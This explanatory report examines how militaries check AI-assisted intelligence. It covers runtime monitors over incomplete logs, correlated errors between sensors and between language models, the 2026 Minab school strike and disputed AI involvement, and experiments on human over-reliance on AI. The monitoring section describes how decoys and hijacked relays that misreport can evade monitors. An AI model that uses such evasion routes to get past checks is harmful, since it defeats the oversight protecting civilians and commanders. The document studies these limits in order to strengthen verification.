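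Other researchers had already worked out the general principle that, in Han's words, "a missing record is not a record of absence". Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, warn that treating an incomplete record as complete can produce false violations as well as missed ones. Their monitor reports a violation only if every possible way of filling the gaps would contain one. Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, likewise consider everything that could have happened in a gap. Neither method would report a violation by the drone, because an authorisation could have been in the gap.

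A monitor can also tell people what information to look for. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, designed an algorithm for checking an organisation's logs against privacy rules, such as the US rules on health data. One of their example rules lets a hospital send out a patient's data if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. If the log doesn't show whether a condition was met, the algorithm checks everything else and returns the part of the rule it could not check. For the drone, the result might be "a violation, unless headquarters authorised entry before 09:05", which an officer could resolve with one call.

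Treating a missing reply as evidence of an enemy can be fatal when the cause is a fault. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot system identified hostile missiles partly by their failure to answer an electronic friend-or-foe signal. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because the power supply to its transponder had failed without the crew knowing. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used.

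There were other causes, including very broad criteria for what counted as a missile, but the inquiry concluded that a reply to the encrypted signal would have prevented the shooting. Two of the recommendations that followed amount to checks on whether evidence is complete. One was that every aircraft should exchange a test signal with a controller after take-off, and the other was that the cockpit warning should come on whenever the transponder fails, for any reason.

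### What monitoring misses

Even with complete evidence, a finding can satisfy every property and be false. A decoy of the right length, parked on firm ground and photographed from two angles, would pass all the checks suggested earlier for a launcher. Defenders of monitoring can reply that they never offered silence as proof, and that the 2.1 per cent chance of error in the example already allows for the 20 of 50 wrong findings that break no rule. This reply is sound only while the measured rates hold. If the enemy switches to better decoys and the monitor catches 10 per cent of wrong findings instead of 60, silence lowers the chance of error only to 4.6 per cent.

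To write a property, people must foresee what a failure will look like, but not what will cause it. The 60-knot limit on a ship's speed catches an impossible jump whether it comes from jamming, two ships with the same identity number or an unforeseen bug. The paper on network traffic concedes, however, that harmful behaviour that obeys every rule will escape any monitor of this kind. When a random audit finds such an error, the staff can write a new property to catch the next one. The monitor will always lag behind new kinds of failure, so it can't replace the audits.

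Monitors can fail, as FirstEnergy's did, and adding a second one gives only limited protection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robotics, points out that duplicate components may share software, communications or power supplies. FirstEnergy's backup computer failed 13 minutes after the main one. A cheaper protection is to test the monitor while it is in use. At irregular intervals, staff could insert an invented ship moving at 200 knots and check that a violation report comes back. If none does, they know they can't treat the recent lack of reports as evidence that there were no violations.

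Such a test would not expose a source that sends misleading reports. A hijacked relay could number its messages correctly and report on time while leaving out whatever the enemy wanted to hide. The usual remedy is to compare the source with an independent one. In a small additional test in the swarm study, the platforms under-reported their own transmissions as 800 bytes in total, below the limit of 900. A separate radio sensor measured 1,200 bytes, which exposed the breach. When the researchers jammed that sensor, the verdict became "unknown".

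The last difficulty is that there may be more alerts than analysts can investigate. In the example, a system that produced 1,000 findings a day would generate 49 violation reports. At four hours each, investigating them would take 196 analyst-hours, more than the 160 that a cell of 20 people has in a day. Checking more properties makes this worse. If 2 per cent of correct findings violated each of 20 properties, independently, about a third of correct findings would violate at least one. People who receive mostly false alarms may ignore the real ones.

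Many violation reports, like the one about the ship's impossible speed, are much quicker to check than a finding. The staff can also count how often each property flags findings that turn out to be right, and repair or drop the worst properties. They should send "unknown" verdicts to a separate queue, because resolving them requires restoring a radio link or taking another photograph, not more analysis. None of this helps if there is no time to act on the report. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

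## When does agreement between sources count as confirmation?

A staff that cannot repeat an analysis can still look for a second source that reports the same thing. As with human experts, the value of the two sources' agreement depends on how independent they are of each other.

### What a second sensor adds

In the launcher example, an alert from one sensor is right only 8.7 per cent of the time. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also reports a launcher at that spot. Like a violation report, the second alert multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

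Odds before any alert: 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999

Likelihood ratio of an alert: 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95

Odds after one alert: 95 to 999, or 8.7 per cent

Odds after two independent alerts: 95 × 95 to 999, or 90 per cent

Now suppose the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms. After the first sensor raises an alert, the second will agree 95 per cent of the time if a launcher is there and 50 per cent of the time if not. Its likelihood ratio is therefore much smaller.

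Likelihood ratio of the second alert: 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

Odds after both alerts: 95 × 1.9 to 999, or 15 per cent

The second sensor confirms about 90 of the 95 real launchers whether or not it is independent of the first. An independent sensor also confirms about 10 of the 999 false alerts, while one that is not independent confirms about 500.

Independence here means that once we know whether a launcher was there, one sensor's reading doesn't help us predict the other's. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Two good sensors should still agree often, because they are observing the same trucks. But two sensors can each be excellent without being conditionally independent, so their separate error rates aren't enough to determine how strongly their agreement counts as confirmation.

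| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | Probability of a launcher when both report one |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 90% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |

Even the best of these falls short of the 95.2 per cent needed for a strike. A third independent sensor would raise the probability to 99.9 per cent.

A staff can measure how often the second sensor repeats the first's false alarms by running it on known examples, but it would need many of them. Even if the second sensor repeated none of 60 false alarms, the true overlap could still be as high as 5 per cent by the rule of three, and the probability that an alert from both sensors is correct could be as low as 64 per cent.

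A second sensor that shares the first one's errors is more useful when it disagrees with the first than when it agrees. If the sensor that repeats half the false alarms detects nothing after an alert, the probability of a launcher drops from 8.7 to 0.9 per cent, which is too low to justify even a drone flight. The army could skip about 500 wasted flights a day but would miss about five launchers.

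### How separate sources come to share errors

Two analyses of the same raw data can agree because the data misled both. If a shadow in a photograph looks like a launcher, two detection programs may both mark it as one, and an analyst who opens the same photograph may make the same mistake. A second photograph from another angle would help, unless the object is a decoy good enough to look like a launcher from both angles.

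Programs that examine different photographs can share errors through their training data. If the people who labelled the training images mistook crane trucks for launchers, every model trained on those labels will tend to make the same mistake. Two products from different companies may also run on the same underlying model, and the buyer may not know that they do.

Agreement between sources isn't confirmation when one is repeating the other. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays a report about an intelligence analysis that a person wrote but that relied on false claims from an AI model. Checking the analysis against the model's output would have shown that the two agreed. The same problem arose without AI before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when nearly all the American intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named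 Curveball, whose story was false.

Fusion software makes it harder to notice when sources are repeating the same observation. The 179 data sources in Central Command's version of Maven could provide 179 separate observations of a site, or a few observations and many copies of them. To tell the difference, an officer would need to know where each feed got its information.

### Programs that failed together

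Engineers once hoped that if different people wrote the same program, their errors would be independent, so a majority vote among the programs would almost always be right. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately but used the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 test cases before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

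Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on only about 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once.

Different students went wrong in the same places without copying from one another, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Several, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

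Les Hatton reanalysed the experiment's data in 1997 and found that three versions voting together were still much more reliable on average than one, though far less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent. Critics objected that the programmers were students, not professionals. Knight and Leveson concluded only that nobody should assume independence merely because different people did the work. The same caution applies to two analysts trained at the same school, or two detectors built to the same specification.

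### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models from different companies also share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one widely used set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

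Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Part of the reason may be that people and models are both prone to certain wrong answers. Whatever the reason, an officer who counts agreements can mistake a shared error for confirmation.

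Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and they picked wrong answers at random, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Now suppose each is wrong on half the questions the other gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the rate Kim and colleagues found. An answer they agreed on would then be wrong about 8 per cent of the time, four times as often.

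The models in that study are now old, but the pattern is still a reason to be cautious about buying several models so that they can check one another. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose frontier models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate the models. Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon against losing any one of them, but without measurements nobody knows how much confidence to place in agreement between their models.

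### Two kinds of sensor for missile warning

Armed forces have thought hardest about independent confirmation in nuclear warning, where acting on a false report could start a war. The United States seeks confirmation of a missile attack from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust soon after launch. Minutes later, when the missiles rise above the horizon, ground radars detect radio waves reflected from them.

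The two kinds of sensor must rely on different physics so that they make different mistakes. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. A heat-sensing satellite would not make that mistake, and a radar would not mistake sunlight on a cloud for a rocket. But two radars of the same design might both mistake the moon for an attack.

Reports from different sensors cannot confirm each other if they all pass through one faulty computer. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and the headquarters that controlled the bombers all showed a large Soviet attack. They were displaying data from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system. Officers discovered the error by checking the satellites and radars directly and finding that they had detected nothing.

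The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow when the new satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov later recalled that the alert had passed all 28 or 29 required levels of checks.

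These checks and the five reported launches were much weaker evidence than they seemed, because they all came from the same satellite data. Whatever caused the first false report could easily cause the next four. Investigators later concluded that the cause was sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the satellite was viewing at an unlucky angle.

Petrov had no confirmation from a different kind of sensor. Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles that were still beyond the horizon, and waiting until they could would have used up much of the time the leadership had to respond. The specialists who watched the satellite's pictures could not see any missiles either, but the lighting was poor, so this was only weak evidence that there had been no launch.

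Petrov did have some evidence from outside the system. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. A report of five launches was therefore improbable if there was an attack, and more probable if the system was faulty. Petrov also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later confirmed that there were no missiles.

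Petrov said he was far from certain. How close the world came to war is disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that one officer could not have caused a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. If so, the requirement for a second kind of sensor was the main safeguard, and Petrov's judgement was an additional one.

Even independent sensors can confirm only what they measure. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. The rocket was real, but it was carrying scientific instruments. A second sensor of any kind would have confirmed the rocket's existence but not its purpose. Similarly, a camera and a radar could both confirm that a building is standing at certain coordinates without establishing whether it is a barracks or a school.

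### The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A teacher who survived said the first missile struck at about 11:16 and another less than a minute later. Teachers were sending the children home because the war had begun, but many parents had not yet arrived.

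Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the site.

The physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security, a law and policy journal, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Video shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighboring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base the same day, and experts found that fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. As of June, according to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

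The school building had once been part of that base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. The New York Times (2026) found in its own review of images that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the school's walls were blue and pink. All this had been visible from above for about ten years by the time of the strike.

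All the information about why the missiles hit the school comes from press reports, most of which rely on unnamed officials. These reports give three main explanations.

People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, still had the building coded as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. The investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had got through.

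The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The software used to develop targets had also displayed such warnings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a different account from the Los Angeles Times. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but the people choosing targets missed it, partly because their computer systems did not exchange data.

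**Over-reliance on AI.** *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) lists this among the causes given in media reports. It is the least settled of the three. Palantir's Maven software was in use that day, reportedly with Anthropic's language model Claude running inside it. But the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

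The number of outlets makes these explanations look better supported than they are. Several articles repeat one original report, and the original reports may rely on officials who had all read the same preliminary findings. The accounts also don't fully agree, because a warning that officers saw and ignored is a different failure from a note that never reached them, although both could have happened.

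The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but it has not released them. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, members of Congress said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed an October Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still unpublished when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November.

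### One old record, many analyses

Too little is known about Minab to use it as evidence of how often targeting software is wrong. No published account shows that a program misidentified the school in an image. An old record could also have misled staff working entirely by hand. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

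If the reports about the target coding are right, they support the narrower lesson that a stale record affects every analysis built on it. Suppose the target list, the map, the software that matches weapons to targets and the officer who reviews the result all describe a building as military. If all four took that description from the same record, they would be just as likely to call the building military if it were a school. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is 1, so it adds no evidence beyond the record itself.

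Human review has the same weakness. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared current satellite images with older ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. A rule on the age of images, like the 72-hour property, would not necessarily have helped either. The label on a building needs a separate age limit, because a satellite image of the school taken the day before the strike would have satisfied the rule even though the label was ten years old.

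Public information showed a school at the site, and the playground was visible on Google Earth. Both sources were independent of the Defense Intelligence Agency's record, so either could have contradicted it. An analyst could probably have found them in much less than the four hours assumed for a full check.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). How much this helps will depend on which data the new software uses. Comparing each target with fresh images and public maps could catch another mistake like the school in Minab, but checking only the existing target records would confirm any mistake already in them.

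## Do people rely on these systems to the right degree?

Audits, confidence scores and independent sources improve decisions only if people respond to them sensibly, and experiments suggest that people often do not. The same person may follow bad advice in one case and ignore good advice in the next, so measuring how much people trust AI in general does little to show whether they rely on it to the right degree.

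Researchers usually test for both mistakes by having people answer a question alone, then showing them the machine's answer and letting them change their minds. When the two answers already agree, the test reveals little, because the person's final answer would probably be the same whether or not they relied on the machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes two measures that deal with this problem. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the machine's answer when they were wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and it was wrong.

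Suppose an officer judges 100 images and then sees the software's answers. In 20 cases the officer was wrong and the software right, and the officer switches to the software's answer in 12 of them, which is a relative AI reliance of 60 per cent. In another 10 cases the officer was right and the software wrong, and the officer keeps the original answer in 7, which is a relative self-reliance of 70 per cent. An officer who always accepted the software's answer would score 100 per cent for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse.

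### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, about half of which was wrong. The experimenters described the source of the advice as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

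People's likelihood of changing their answer after advice from the AI rose and then fell as their background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, experience and familiarity. The estimated likelihood was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

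These rates do not show who relied on the AI to the right degree, because a change of answer can be an improvement or a mistake. Among survey participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. However, few participants were at the top of the AI background scale. Only 25 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

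In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Changed their answer | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| After any advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| After advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
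| After advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| To the AI's answer, when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer, and adjusts for differences such as age and skill at the task. The 95 per cent intervals are 4 to 12 per cent for the cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the public. The paper is inconsistent about the overall rates, which its summary tables give as 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the cadets changed their answers much less often in both sets of figures.

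The cadets also considered how well tested the source was, while the public hardly did. This is a good habit, but it could not help them here because the experimenters made the "well-tested" sources wrong as often as the others.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds, and conclude that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading, because for the cadets it is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). If so, a cadet whose first answer was correct and matched the AI's would count as having rejected correct advice by keeping it. The experiment is therefore much more informative about over-reliance than about under-reliance.

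The study also cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, when many more people had used AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for this, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military academy. The cadets were also students rather than serving analysts who do this work every day.

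### Radiologists with a better AI

The best evidence about professionals comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. They saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged the radiologists' answers against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

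The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did take the estimates into account, since the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. Seeing the AI's estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain.

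Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (0.26, where 1 is correct). Evidence that should have multiplied their estimated odds of disease by 10 multiplied them by only 10^0.26, or about 1.8. This mistake alone could not have made their decisions worse than they would have been without AI, because their estimates would still have moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

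The other mistake was to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. An officer makes the same mistake by counting two analyses of one photograph as two sources. This mistake can lead people to change a correct answer.

Because of these mistakes, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by the AI. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, still brought the radiologists' estimates 4 per cent closer to the specialists' verdict. An analyst who has read an informant's report may likewise have information that an image detector lacks.

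People can also fail to benefit from much newer systems. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study in which members of the public consulted leading language models about medical scenarios. The participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their usual sources.

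### Fact-checkers who spent less time

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and could search the web. The researchers had recalibrated the model's probabilities beforehand. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

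The participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 73.3 per cent they would have scored by always following the AI. But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, which is no help, people were right 62 per cent of the time. When it gave less than 33 or more than 69 per cent, they would have done better to follow it.

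People also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI put the chance at 50 per cent. Saving effort on easy cases is sensible, and the researchers found that it did little damage to people's judgement. The larger problem was overconfidence, as 29 per cent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Participants gave the AI's evidence roughly the right weight but their own too much, whereas the radiologists had given the AI's too little. Either mistake leads people to overrule an AI that is right, but the remedies differ, because praising the AI will not make people less sure of themselves.

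The researchers then tested five ways of dividing the work with a new group of participants.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without it | 74.7% |
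| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

The best arrangement beat both people with AI advice and the AI alone. Almost all of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements it was unsure about added 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

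An army could not copy this arrangement unchanged, because the experiment treated all errors as equally bad, drew its statements from the same database that the researchers had used for the recalibration, and included no one trying to fool the model. A good decoy produces the kind of confident error that this arrangement would let through without human review.

### Why steady accuracy makes people less watchful

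People can make more mistakes with a more dependable machine. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits the tendency, already noted, to miss rare errors, while a system whose accuracy varies probably keeps its users checking. The fact-checking paper cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which people performed better overall with a less accurate AI because they put in more effort.

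This is rarely a reason to buy a worse system. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer reviews 1,000 reports from each of two systems:

| | Wrong reports | Officer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily accurate system | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Variable system | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The officer catches 70 per cent of the variable system's errors and only 20 per cent of the steady system's, but the steady system still leads to far fewer mistakes. The finding undermines the credit that organisations give to human review. If reviewers catch 70 per cent of the mistakes in a trial of an early, error-prone version, they will probably catch a smaller share once the software has improved.

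### When the crew of the Vincennes got it wrong

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that rejecting a machine's output can be as harmful as accepting it. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

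The US Navy's investigation suggests that distrust of the Aegis system may not have been why the Vincennes shot down the airliner. The ship's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had transmitted a military one. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. They seem to have misread the data because they expected an attack. If so, they needed a display they could read correctly during a battle. More trust in Aegis would not have saved the airliner, because the crew thought they were already acting on what it showed.

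False alarms can also lead people to reject good information later, even when it comes from a human. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper describe an incident on an aircraft carrier training off Virginia, where a junior sailor reported a dangerous aerial threat that the software had identified. The officer in charge nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that such a threat could not be there. The sailor did not know that the software was set to give every contact the most dangerous label it could not rule out. Afterwards the officer distrusted the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, who needed nearly half the deployment to regain that trust.

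Dorton and Harper collected nine stories from people with experience of intelligence work, four about gaining trust in an AI tool and five about losing it. In eight of them, it mattered whether the person understood the tool. One collector of signals intelligence learned to use a tool to point out signals a person might have missed, but not to classify them, because it was bad at that. Nine stories are too few to show how common these experiences are, but they come from the kind of people who would use these systems, while most experiments study other people.

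### Explanations and source links

Explanations have had disappointing results in most experiments, though these stories suggest they should help. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that explanations could increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. In one of those studies, people who received explanations thought more highly of the answers and asked fewer follow-up questions. Raees and Papangelis found that deductive explanations improved appropriate reliance, but they found no effect from explanations that cite similar examples or point to influential features. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that experts should verify a system's outputs instead of trying to explain them afterwards.

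Links to sources have a better record than explanations. Blanchard and colleagues report that links and noticeable inconsistencies both reduced reliance on wrong answers. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge, whereas a source makes the answer easier to check. For example, an officer can open a linked image in seconds.

What the sailors wanted may be consistent with the experiments' results, because the sailors mostly wanted to know how a tool worked in general, including its settings and weaknesses, while the experiments mostly tested explanations of single answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A note that a detector often mistakes crane trucks for launchers in woodland may therefore be more useful than a heatmap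 of today's image.

### Confidence displays and warnings

Showing people the machine's uncertainty may not calibrate their trust. Raees and Papangelis list this step among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, and uncertain estimates made the radiologists less accurate. In the fact-checking experiment, participants did as well with three broad levels of probability as with exact figures, so a more precise display may add little.

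*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of presenting a language model's advice, in an experiment with 400 people. One added a disclaimer, another highlighted the uncertain parts of the answer, and the third gave reasoning that implied the answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out. Participants solved either logic problems from a law school admission test or problems that required estimating a number. For the estimates, the researchers measured the weight of advice:

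weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 1 means adopting the advice outright, which fewer people did when they saw the disclaimer or the highlighting.

Accepting less advice is an improvement only if people reject the bad advice and keep the good. The interventions mostly failed by that standard, because they reduced over-reliance without generally improving appropriate reliance. According to the paper, results from one task may not hold for another.

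General warnings have the weakest record in Blanchard and colleagues' review. Telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far they followed its diagnoses. A more specific warning worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the first experiment, 175 people classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI's recommendation was wrong for 10 of the 60 samples, all of the same kind. The experimenters told one group that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time, another that it was right 80 per cent of the time, and a third nothing.

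The uninformed group increasingly followed the AI's mistakes as the task went on. The group told the AI was "20 per cent wrong" did not, and by the second half of the AI-assisted phase it was making significantly fewer of these errors. It did no worse on the samples where the AI was right, so the warning had not made people reject the AI's advice indiscriminately. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but their direct comparison of the two informed groups found no significant difference.

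When the experimenters later asked how often the AI had been wrong, the uninformed group's average guess was 22 per cent. The true figure was 17 per cent, and both informed groups guessed higher. So the uninformed participants knew roughly how often the AI was wrong but followed its mistakes anyway. Knowing a system's error rate, which an audit can supply, is evidently not enough to make people act on it.

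In the third experiment, with 243 people, those who had both the AI and a warning still made more errors than those who worked without the AI, so a warning label cannot be relied on to make a poor system safe. The result does not show that armies would do better without software, because the task was easy enough for people to do well alone.

### Answering first, and planted errors

Analysts could study each photograph before seeing the yellow box, as auditors should. Raees and Papangelis found that appropriate reliance improved with "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring them to give their own first. Asking for a second opinion also helped.

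The evidence that answering first helps is weaker than one might expect from the number of studies. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used a procedure of this kind, but mainly to measure reliance, and a study in which everyone answers first cannot show whether doing so helps. Answering first is also not complete protection. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did so, and the public still switched to the AI's answer in 18 per cent of the easier rounds where the AI was wrong.

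Forming an independent view of a target also takes the four hours of work that the software was supposed to save, so a staff could require it only for a small share of reports.

Planting known errors takes far fewer resources. Airport security agencies insert pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images their staff examine, to keep them attentive and measure how many threats they catch. An intelligence staff could do the same with false launcher reports in everyday work, not just in audits. The finding about steady accuracy suggests that this would help, because errors would no longer be so rare. But too many planted errors could make analysts trust the system too little. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who saw an AI fail early on followed its advice less, and warn that seeing such failures can also make people too reluctant to use it. The staff would also have to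 keep planted reports from reaching anyone who might act on them, as happened with the test data that caused the American false alarm of 1979.

### Do violation reports change what people do?

None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table tested whether violation reports change how much people rely on a system, and Raees and Papangelis do not list such reports among the common interventions. The closest evidence concerns source links and noticeable inconsistencies, which violation reports resemble because they point to particular events that a reader can check. A track that shows a ship moving at 180 knots contains an obvious inconsistency, so it is reasonable to expect that a violation report would make people less likely to rely on a bad track.

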